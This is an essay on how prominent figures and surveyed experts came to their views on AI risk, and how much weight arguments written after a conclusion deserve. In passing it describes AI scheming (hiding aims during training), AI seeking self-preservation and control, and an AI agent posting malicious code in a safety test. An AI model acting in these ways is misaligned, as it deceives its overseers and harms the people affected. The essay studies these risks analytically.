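A stated reason can therefore play no part in causing a judgement, as when someone praises the dark hair of a woman they did not choose. It can also help to cause the judgement, as some of the reasons in the moral dilemmas probably did, or it may entrench the judgement afterwards, as Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest. A reason's role can change over time. An author might first use an argument to defend a hunch and years later come to depend on it, so that refuting it would now change their mind even though it played no part in forming the view.

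Authors may not remember this sequence correctly. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had chosen to write the essays tended to change their minds. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A control group remembered accurately. An author who says "I have always thought this" may be making the same sincere mistake.

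When authors explain why they came to fear AI, or why they stopped worrying about it, they are likely to mention arguments and evidence, because those are respectable causes of a belief. Their explanations may be correct, particularly if they weighed a few specific considerations and wrote the account soon afterwards. They are less likely to mention which side's case they read first, or what their friends believed, even if these had more influence. Morris and colleagues' encouraging results are about choices that people had just made, but views on AI risk usually form over years.

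Authors are no better at saying what would change their minds. The students who read the Updike scene without the description of the messy crib wrongly predicted that it would have made the scene more moving. An author who says that a particular discovery would end or start their worry is making a similar prediction about themselves. Notes written while the view was forming are better evidence than a later account, and the best evidence is what the author did when one of their reasons failed.

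## How people in the AI risk debate came to their views

Several prominent people have publicly changed their minds about AI risk and explained why. People often misjudge the causes of their own opinions, so it helps to check their explanations against what happened, including which reason failed, how long they kept the old view afterwards, and what they lost by giving it up. Surveys cover many more experts, most of whom never announced a change of mind.

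### People who became more worried

Yudkowsky now argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, but he began by trying to build it as fast as he could. According to the critical essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, until at least 1999 he expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. This expectation was a large part of the case for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build AI.

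In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that a new insight into optimization, the process by which a system steers towards its goals, made him realise in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been deadly. He says he had avoided revising his views for six years. Even after he noticed that an AI would have to be made friendly to people, he built careful arguments for continuing at full speed, "just as I had planned to do before". He blames this partly on status, since people in that field lost respect if they admitted "I'm not ready to write code". He had also believed since childhood that the future could not really go wrong.

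By this account, his case for speed started from its conclusion, because he had the plan before the arguments and kept it after a serious problem came to light. But he wrote the account six years later, when he held the opposite view and had reason to portray his younger self as a rationalizer. After changing his mind, he still expected extinction unless the right AI project succeeded, though he now saw AI itself as the main danger.

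Geoffrey Hinton believed for some 50 years that biological intelligence was better than digital intelligence, but he changed his mind after one of his own projects failed. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* describes how he tried to design AI that would run on as little power as a brain. His version used less power but performed worse. It also passed on what it knew slowly, as a human teacher does, whereas ordinary digital models can share what they learn across thousands of machines. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had once thought AI would take up to 50 years to outsmart people, but later reduced his estimate to between five and 20.

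These discoveries are about how capable AI will become. Hinton needed a further argument to conclude that it might take over. He argues that control helps with almost any goal, so an AI that can set its own subgoals will seek more of it, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects this step. He told an interviewer that he completely disagreed that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. Hinton's account therefore explains why he changed his mind about how capable AI will become, but not why he and LeCun disagree about whether it would seek control.

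Hinton's long-time media handler at Google warned him that his change of view could overshadow everything else he had achieved. But he was 75, gave his age as one reason for leaving the company, and told Toronto Life that he didn't care about his legacy. He also received more than a thousand interview requests and tried a paid speech in Las Vegas, choosing the offer with the highest fee.

Bengio's account is the most detailed, and he wrote it within months of the events. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on with his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would benefit greatly before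 then.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was missing and had spent years trying to add. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to five to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more widely about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

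Bengio's earlier calm passes the test for conclusion-first argument fairly well, because it depended on human-level AI being far off and he gave it up within months once he stopped believing that. He judges himself more harshly. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) quotes him as saying that psychologists call this "motivated cognition", in which people don't allow thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are. He says he experienced his own research this way until he began to think about his children's future. Both descriptions could be right. A wish to think well of his work may have kept him from examining the timeline, even though his view did depend on it.

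Bengio also wrote, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If he meant this, he reached his conclusion against his wishes, though people who give warnings have an obvious reason to say such things.

### People who became less worried

Alex Turner moved in the other direction and also had a lot to lose, since he had written two papers on why AI systems would tend to seek power. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he says he misdirected thousands of hours into such proofs because he misunderstood how training works. He had assumed that training a system with rewards makes it want reward, but he came to see reward as mainly a tool for controlling how strongly each example changes the system.

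Turner mainly criticises the counting argument for scheming. Scheming means that an AI behaves well during training while hiding its real aims. According to the argument, many hidden aims would produce good behaviour in training but only a few honest aims would, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who point out that a neural network could memorise its training examples in far more ways than it could learn the general rule behind them. By the same reasoning, networks should almost never work on new examples, but they often do.

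Turner undid the increase in worry that this argument had caused, which suggests that his belief had depended on it. He still worried about risks that had other grounds, including misuse by governments and competitive pressure to automate decisions. His reassurance also did not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about very long training on real-world outcomes, he agreed that it "could be a very bad idea". Readers can therefore check whether his reassurance still applies by looking at how developers train their systems.

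The writer of the blog Deep Dish read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* around 2016, worried for years, and explained in 2025 why that worry had "dropped off a cliff". The writer argued that current AI has no drive to preserve itself and can't create new explanations, and that even if this is wrong, a mind able to create explanations would arrive at good moral ones. Either argument alone would be enough to keep the writer calm, which may simply mean there are two good reasons but also makes the view hard to change. After hundreds of replies, the writer reported in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* changing one part of the argument and "doubling down on another part". AI systems have since made new contributions to theoretical physics, which is some evidence against the claim that they can't create new explanations.

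Other writers say less about what caused their views. In *My AI Vibes Are Shifting*, Nathan Young lowers his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to about 1%. He says the post took about 30 minutes to write and calls the numbers "vibes", a more modest claim than most authors make for their estimates. In *Rethinking AI*, the sceptic Sarah Constantin says she seriously underrated the AI industry and was wrong to expect that AI-trained industrial robots wouldn't happen. She still doubts that current models have the kind of agency needed to protect themselves or gather resources. Keeping that doubt was reasonable, because her mistake about robots doesn't bear directly on agency.

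Bengio also became more hopeful in 2026, telling Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. Because he founded LawZero, he has an interest in concluding that its method is promising. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he says that he first moved from anxiety to a more positive attitude by concentrating on what he could do, and then started looking for a way to make AI safe by design. He therefore wanted a solution before he had one, as most researchers do. Critics doubt that the idea would work well in practice and think it may arrive too late, according to 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026).

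### Do experts' views follow from the arguments?

If experts reached their views by weighing the main arguments, they should at least know them. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 people who had published research or worked in machine learning. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study.

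Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tend to want slower development.

Many in the sample did not know basic safety concepts. About 47% knew the alignment problem (how to make AI pursue human values) well or fairly well. Fewer knew instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining power would be useful to AI systems with very different goals, which is Hinton's argument about subgoals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14% of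 respondents accepted roughly this conclusion while knowing at most the name of the idea. Some may have met the argument under another name.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. The evidence for this is weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. A sceptic could add that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts.

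The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

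The published figures imply that these averages come from only seven or eight safety researchers and about 14 people in industry.

Participants also read a short text, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Their views may not have depended on arguments, or a few minutes' reading may have contained nothing new or persuasive enough. Longer conversations may do more. Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and put the main safety arguments to them. Five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

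A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), found a different relationship between knowledge and worry. It surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

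This is roughly what one would expect if arguments matter, because they should most affect people who haven't heard them. But Soares is an advocate and a co-author of the study, and his audience may have felt pressure to agree. The estimates from before the talk are more revealing, because they were no lower among people who knew little about the arguments. These newcomers had apparently become worried without learning the case in detail. After the talk, people who knew more tended to give lower estimates than newcomers, whereas in Field's sample those who knew more were more worried. Both samples were self-selected, and together they don't support a general rule that learning the arguments makes people more or less worried.

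In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and causal relationships, and seldom about present facts. Pessimistic conclusions averaged slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47), perhaps because pessimists felt a greater need to justify themselves.

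Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun gave three separate arguments for his conclusion that the risks are manageable. One was that personal AI assistants would block manipulation by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, gave a single argument whose premises jointly support his conclusion. If these arguments match their private reasoning, refuting one premise should matter more to Yampolskiy than to LeCun. But Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasons a speaker gives may not be the ones that produced the opinion.

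### What each side says about the other's motives

Each side accuses the other of having ulterior motives. The accusation is only useful if someone with that motive would behave differently from someone reading the evidence honestly.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the drive to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Their acronym covers transhumanism, which favours enhancing people through technology, rationalism, effective altruism and four others. They argue that this movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They mainly criticise the attempt to build such AI, so the charge applies to enthusiasts as well as to people who warn about it. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything.

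The evidence that ideology is the main cause of warnings about AI risk is mixed. Ideology may explain why some people took up the subject decades ago, but it is a poor guide to which side they took. Yudkowsky was as enthusiastic about technology when he was urging faster AI development as when he later warned about it, and Turner rejected central arguments of a field he had worked in for years. Hinton and Bengio say they became alarmed because of research results and new AI systems.

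A milder version of the charge is that people adopt the views of their community. The large gap between safety researchers and academics in Field's survey fits this, but the same gap would appear if worried people chose safety careers, or if studying the subject made people worry.

Some critics explain their opponents' views psychologically. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes Yudkowsky's view to an obsession with death. That obsession could equally have driven his earlier hope that AI would save humanity from nanotechnology, so it doesn't explain why he changed his mind. Deep Dish is unconvinced by the warnings but is embarrassed by fellow sceptics who explain why their opponents believe something instead of showing that it is false.

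Another charge is that warnings make AI companies look powerful and responsible. If that is why people give warnings, we would expect executives to give them while continuing to build AI. Many do, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed a 2023 statement calling extinction risk a global priority. Goldman reports Bengio's view that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition encourages them to see their work as inherently beneficial. But Hinton signed the same statement after leaving Google, and Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence. Neither was promoting an AI product, though Soares does have a book to sell and an institute whose importance depends on the danger being real.

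The matching charge against people who play down AI risk is that they are protecting their careers and investments. If so, people in industry should be noticeably less worried than academics. In Field's survey they were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but with about 14 people from industry, the difference could easily be chance. They were slightly less likely, though, to say that AI can always be turned off or that safety work wastes time. The comparison gives the charge little support, but it is not a strong test because academics also have careers in AI to protect.

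Bengio adds that people may accept reassuring arguments to avoid the thought that their work is harmful. If so, those with the most invested should be the last to change their minds. Hinton and Bengio changed relatively early, after decades of work on the technology, but they may be exceptions. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, told Toronto Life that people rarely see anyone in this debate change sides, which is partly why Hinton's announcement attracted so much attention. There are no news stories about researchers who look away from the danger, as Bengio says he once did, or about people who privately stop worrying but stay in safety jobs.

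### Arguments written after a change of mind

When someone gives up a view that suited them because a reason for it failed, they evidently held the view partly for that reason. Turner's loss of faith in his own research is good evidence of this kind, and so is Bengio's response to GPT-4. Hinton's change of view is slightly weaker evidence because he was close to retirement. Bengio's optimism in 2026 is weaker still because it favours his own project, though it could be correct.

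This evidence applies to the time when a person changes their mind. Afterwards they have a new position to defend, and often a new audience, job or reputation that depends on it. Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he asked people with strong views on both sides, including himself, to examine why they felt so certain. Hinton's failed low-power project helps explain what he believed in early 2023, but it is much less useful for judging how he chose the arguments he gave in Toronto in November 2026, after more than three years as one of the best-known people warning about AI.

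## Estimating the base rate and what it does to an argument's weight

Only a few of the people who argue about AI risk in public have left a detailed account of how they came to their views. For the rest, a reader has to start from the base rate, the share of public AI risk arguments that are conclusion-first. Psychologists have measured several related things, but nobody has measured this share.

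### Why no laboratory figure fits

Retention rates come closest to an estimate of the base rate. In the second experiment by Trouche and colleagues, between 78% and 86% of people kept their first answer to a logic problem, depending on who is counted. But 57% of all the answers were right at that stage, and people should keep a right answer.

Looking only at people who kept a wrong answer doesn't help much, because they thought their reason was sound. A conclusion-first author would keep the conclusion even after seeing the reason fail, but the experimenters did not tell participants that their reasons had failed.

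Moral dumbfounding rates mostly measure how many people admit they have no reason left, so they exclude anyone who always has another argument ready. Choice-blindness rates are even less suitable, because participants who defend a switched answer are no longer defending their original conclusion.

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, measured how much people's wishes affect their beliefs. Participants saw a coloured ball and estimated the chance that it came from urn X rather than urn Y. The ball could have come from either of two carts holding different mixtures, and the same colour could point to X in one cart and to Y in the other. When participants stood to earn more if the answer was X, their estimates for X rose by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Most of that rise came from the roughly 17% of participants who relied on whichever cart fitted the ball better. Their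 estimates rose by 8.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for the majority, who considered both carts. Under a different statistical model, about a third of participants belonged to the more biased group, so even this simple experiment doesn't give a single rate.

All these tasks last only minutes, with little at stake. People who write about AI risk have also chosen to do so in public, and this selection could raise or lower the rate a lot, though nobody knows which. Suppose 30% of people with an opinion on AI risk settled on it before finding arguments for it. If they are three times as likely as everyone else to publish, they will make up 56% of authors. If they are half as likely, perhaps because editors turn down weak arguments, they will make up about 18%.

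### Does expertise lower the rate?

Many of the best-known authors in this debate are scientists. Mercier and Heintz (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* and concluded that scientists have the same myside bias as other people.

In one early experiment, scientists had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three numbers. Fewer than 40% found it, and many stuck to hypotheses that their own tests had ruled out. A comparison group of ministers of religion seemed better at questioning their own ideas. The puzzle was unrelated to the scientists' fields, but Michael Mahoney found a similar bias when he asked psychologists to review a fake article in their own field. They were much more critical if its results went against the theory they favoured.

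Some of that is reasonable, since a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. But the reviewers also gave the article's presentation of its data lower ratings, and those ratings should not have depended on what the data showed. In a later experiment by Jonathan Koehler, scientists' ratings of congenial and uncongenial articles differed most on the vaguest criteria. Mercier and Heintz suspect that the scientists used the vagueness to reject conclusions they disliked.

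Scientists do something similar. In the laboratories that Kevin Dunbar and his colleagues observed, researchers blamed technical problems for nearly 90% of the results that contradicted their expectations. Mercier and Heintz doubt that the tests were wrong that often. Senior scientists dismissed unexpected results less readily than junior scientists did, presumably because they had learned to anticipate their colleagues' objections.

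The 90% figure isn't necessarily a base rate, because someone who suspects the equipment first may still change their mind later. Geologists developed the theory of plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, and by the end of the 1970s close to 90% of an American sample considered it established. Across several such episodes, older scientists were only slightly slower than younger ones to accept a new theory. So myside bias is common among scientists, but most don't seem to keep a theory regardless of the reasons for it.

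Mercier and Heintz attribute scientists' strong arguments to the conditions they work under rather than to a special ability to reason. Scientists who make weak arguments have papers rejected and lose reputation, and they share enough beliefs with their colleagues to guess what those colleagues will object to. Isaac Newton made sure the arguments in his *Principia* were sound because he expected his peers to examine them closely, but he made do with vague allegories in his private alchemical notes.

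Both conditions are probably weaker in public argument about AI risk. A speaker who gives a weak answer on a podcast rarely suffers much for it, and the camps do not agree on what would settle the question. Even an excellent computer scientist may therefore argue more loosely about AI takeover than about computer science.

Philosophers are another useful test, because arguments about future AI often rely on imagined cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read such cases affected their moral judgements about as much as it affected other people's. The study gave no support to philosophers who defend their use of imagined cases by saying that professionals judge them more reliably than other people do.

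A larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had them in other subjects. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone saves five people either by switching the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person, or by pushing someone into its path. Of those who read about the switch first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first.

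The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and the same was true of those who claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had a stable opinion. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce the effect either. Wording mattered even more. When two rescue plans were described in terms of how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the riskier plan, compared with 32% when the plans were described in terms of how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

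These results show that irrelevant details can affect experts' judgements, which is different from starting with a conclusion and then finding arguments for it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested that more directly by asking about general principles. In their 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. 62% accepted it in one order and 46% in the other, so some apparently chose the principle to fit verdicts they had just given. But in the follow-up the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Philosophers still adjusted a different principle, about harming people face to face, to fit the cases they had read, while the other academics did not detectably do so. The evidence that experts fit principles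 to their verdicts is therefore suggestive but inconsistent.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) report slightly more encouraging results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five well-known biases. Both groups were biased overall, but the philosophers were less biased on two of the five.

Political opinions might be a better comparison than trolley problems, since people care about them as much as they care about AI. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined 71 research teams that had used the same data to estimate how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Of the estimates by teams that favoured tougher immigration laws, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% for teams that favoured looser ones. The results differed largely because the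 teams chose different statistical models.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reported that Borjas and Breznau's coding of academic disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates by four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. With those estimates included, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the effect was missing from 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis that the critics tried. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

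An effect that appears in three versions out of 84 is weak evidence, and the raw differences between the teams' average estimates were small even in the original paper. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) also describes an earlier project in which 29 teams analysed one dataset and reached different answers, and neither their prior beliefs nor their expertise explained the differences. So it would be wrong to assume that experts usually find what they hope to find, at least when they work on shared data and know that others will compare the results.

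### What range is defensible

The evidence makes a base rate near zero or 100% hard to believe, but it doesn't provide an estimate between them. A rate near zero would mean that people who write about AI risk are far better than others at letting go of a view. Scientists and philosophers show no such advantage, and few of the students Perkins interviewed gave up even a snap judgement. A rate near 100% doesn't fit with how geologists came to accept plate tectonics, or with Turner and Bengio, who changed their views on AI risk when their reasons failed.

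A base rate of about 20% to 80% of the people who argue publicly about AI risk seems defensible. This range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, and no one could prove that 10% or 90% is wrong. It is most useful for testing whether a conclusion about an argument depends on the assumed rate.

The same range should apply to warnings and reassurances. Psychologists have found myside bias in people on both sides of every issue they have studied in this way, and people in each camp of the AI debate have jobs, friendships and reputations tied to their view. Evidence about a particular author can justify a higher or lower figure for that author, but a reader's dislike of the conclusion cannot.

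### The hired arguer and the diamond

How much the base rate matters depends on whether an argument written to support a fixed conclusion is any evidence for it. *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that reasons added after the author has fixed the conclusion are not. In its example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Several signs are weak evidence of which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B outbids the other owner for the services of a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out every sign that favours A.

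Yudkowsky points out that once the arguer has written the bottom line, nothing added above it can make it more likely to be true. The arguer would have written the same line wherever the diamond was, so the line shows only which owner paid more. A curious inquirer lists all the signs for both boxes, weighs them, then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Different signs would have led the inquirer to a different number, so the number is evidence about the boxes.

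One objection is that an argument's origin has no bearing on its quality. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy. In *Against the Bottom Line*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one participant notes that a mathematical proof is no less correct because someone set out to prove the theorem. The post's author says that he always argues with a conclusion in mind and would not know where to look without one. Others answer that such a conclusion is not really a bottom line if he would drop it when the argument failed, and by the same test his argument would not be conclusion-first.

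Robert Millikan's work on electric charge is a good example of a biased search that led to the truth. Millikan believed that charge comes in units of a fixed size, and he measured the unit by observing drops of oil. Mercier and Heintz recount that he published only 58 of his 140 observations, and that historians agree his belief in the unit guided the selection. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft also started out believing in a fixed unit, but his own results convinced him that smaller charges existed. Millikan turned out to be right, and he won a Nobel Prize.

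But a reader of both men's papers at the time could not have known that Millikan's selection was sound, and would have had good reason to ask about the 82 missing observations. Knowing how he had chosen his data would have shown the reader what else to check, though it would not have refuted him.

Yudkowsky warns against using his parable to dismiss unwelcome arguments. If the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, he says, it is still probably daytime. The blogger dkl9 (2023) adds in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing case is hard work, and usually harder when the claim is false. If so, a convincing case is some evidence for a claim even when a hired arguer makes it.

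### What the reader cannot check

Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, largely reconciles the two positions. Suppose a coin is biased so that it lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says that the chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to report. A little arithmetic bears him out:

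- If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing how they landed, the chance is 89%.
- If the speaker looked at all ten and would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, it is 59%.
- If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%.

The listener hears the same true sentence in each case. An author who starts from the conclusion is most like the speaker who picks out three heads, and the more flips that speaker can choose from, the weaker the report is as evidence about the coin. Even a coin that favours tails would nearly always land heads at least three times in a hundred flips. Writers on AI risk have a great many facts, experiments and historical comparisons to choose from.

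*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested how this kind of selection affects data analysis. The researchers gave AI agents opposite opinions on four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposite opinions got nearly the same results. The gap grew with each round as they chose which models to try next, and it grew again when they chose which one to report. Agents with opposite views on immigration still reached opposite conclusions after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real effect.

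Readers of the final reports could seldom tell that anything was wrong. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. In 78% of a sample of 40, most of the human experts assigned to the report found no major error either. The AI reviewer did not pass one side's reports significantly more often than the other's on any of the four questions. Human authors may search less thoroughly than software that can fit 100 models in 15 minutes, and the human experts often disagreed with one another. Still, the results suggest that when a question leaves room for choice in the analysis, someone who sees only the finished report can judge a false claim to be about as well supported as a true one.

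An argument's origin therefore matters mostly for what a reader cannot check, above all the evidence the author left out. For example, anyone can verify that an AI agent posted malicious code in the safety test Christiano described, but it is harder to find out how many similar tests passed without incident. Similarly, a reader can look up how slowly factories adopted electricity, but may not notice if someone offering reassurance has left out technologies that spread quickly.

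A one-sided argument is less of a worry for a reader who already knows the other side's case. Yudkowsky says that someone annoyed by an argument usually knows their own side's best points, so they can't assume the author has left out more evidence in their favor. The facts in the argument still count. But someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side should be wary.

### A formula for the discount

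A likelihood ratio makes this discount precise. It measures how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Readers multiply their prior odds, the odds they gave the claim beforehand, by this ratio to get their new odds. If a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

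Here the observation is that an author has produced an argument for the claim that the reader finds persuasive. Let *c* be the share of authors who are conclusion-first. They manage to produce a persuasive argument with probability *s*₁ if the claim is true and *s*₀ if it is false. For the other authors, who follow the evidence, these probabilities are *t*₁ and *t*₀. The likelihood ratio is then

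LR = [*c s*₁ + (1 − *c*) *t*₁] / [*c s*₀ + (1 − *c*) *t*₀]

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI risk, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose authors who start from the conclusion keep searching for a persuasive argument for the claim, and find one 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Authors who follow the evidence end up with a persuasive argument for the claim 60% of the time if it is true, but only 10% if it is false.

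| Share of conclusion-first authors (*c*) | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 2.75 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 11% |

If only a fifth of authors are conclusion-first, the likelihood ratio drops by more than half, because those authors write two thirds of the persuasive arguments for false claims. But a persuasive argument still deserves some weight at any share from 20% to 80%, so ignoring it completely would also be a mistake.

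*c* is the share of conclusion-first authors among everyone who sets out to argue about the claim, including those who fail to persuade. With these inputs and a 10% prior, conclusion-first authors who make up 20% of that group would write 57% of the persuasive arguments. Someone who estimated *c* from persuasive arguments alone would therefore discount those arguments twice.

An author's failure to make a good case can be more informative than success. With the same inputs, if an author is known to be conclusion-first, a good argument multiplies the odds by only 1.13, but failure to find one halves them, because someone so determined would probably have found a good argument if the claim were true. A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* makes the same point about known partisans. But an author who finds no good argument may never publish, so readers seldom learn about these failures.

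The formula also shows why checking helps. Suppose the reader examines the argument closely and knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing, so that conclusion-first authors can persuade them of a false claim only 20% of the time instead of 80%. The likelihood ratio is then 5.5 if a fifth of authors are conclusion-first and 4.7 if four fifths are, so the base rate hardly matters. For a proof that a computer has verified, it does not matter at all.

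An author's first intuition can also be evidence. Suppose conclusion-first authors choose to argue for a claim 70% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false. With the same success rates as before, their persuasive arguments would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 1.13. Assuming intuition is this reliable may be realistic for an experienced engineer looking at a beam, but it is harder to justify for predictions about AI takeover.

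Using different base rates for the two sides can do more harm than using the same wrong rate for both. Suppose a reader thinks AI takeover has a 10% chance, then reads one persuasive warning and one equally persuasive reassurance. If the reader applies the same rate to both, the arguments cancel and the estimate stays at 10%. If the reader instead assumes that 80% of people giving warnings are conclusion-first, but only 20% of people giving reassurances are, the estimate falls to about 5%. Swapping the two rates raises it to about 19%. Readers who already distrust one side can easily do this without noticing.

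### When someone who disagreed accepts the argument

We can do a similar calculation with real data from the experiment by Trouche and colleagues. They did not calculate likelihood ratios, but they published the figures needed to work them out.

After giving reasons, participants kept 87% of their valid first answers and 83% of their invalid ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so standing by an answer was almost no evidence that it was right. Among participants who did not notice when the researchers later switched their answer, the ratio was 0.76/0.80, or 0.95. Neither ratio is reliably different from 1.

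The people who missed the switch took their own arguments for a stranger's and believed they had given a different answer. They accepted 57% of the arguments for valid answers and 31% of those for invalid ones, a ratio of about 1.8. Of these 86 people, 37 (43%) had originally given a valid answer. Of the 36 arguments they accepted, 21 (58%) were for valid answers. In the first experiment, the acceptance rates were 59% and 34%, a ratio of about 1.7.

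So an author's confidence after writing an argument should carry very little weight, and the argument's acceptance by someone who disagreed should carry more. The figure of 1.8 is rough, because with so few participants the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3. It also comes from short logic problems that have a correct answer. Readers can't check a long argument about AI takeover as reliably, so the ratio for such arguments may well be lower.

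We can multiply the ratios for several readers only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reader's failure to see a flaw makes it no more likely that the next will miss it. In that case, if three people who had disagreed all accepted an argument, the combined ratio would be 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 5.8, enough to raise a 10% chance to 39%.

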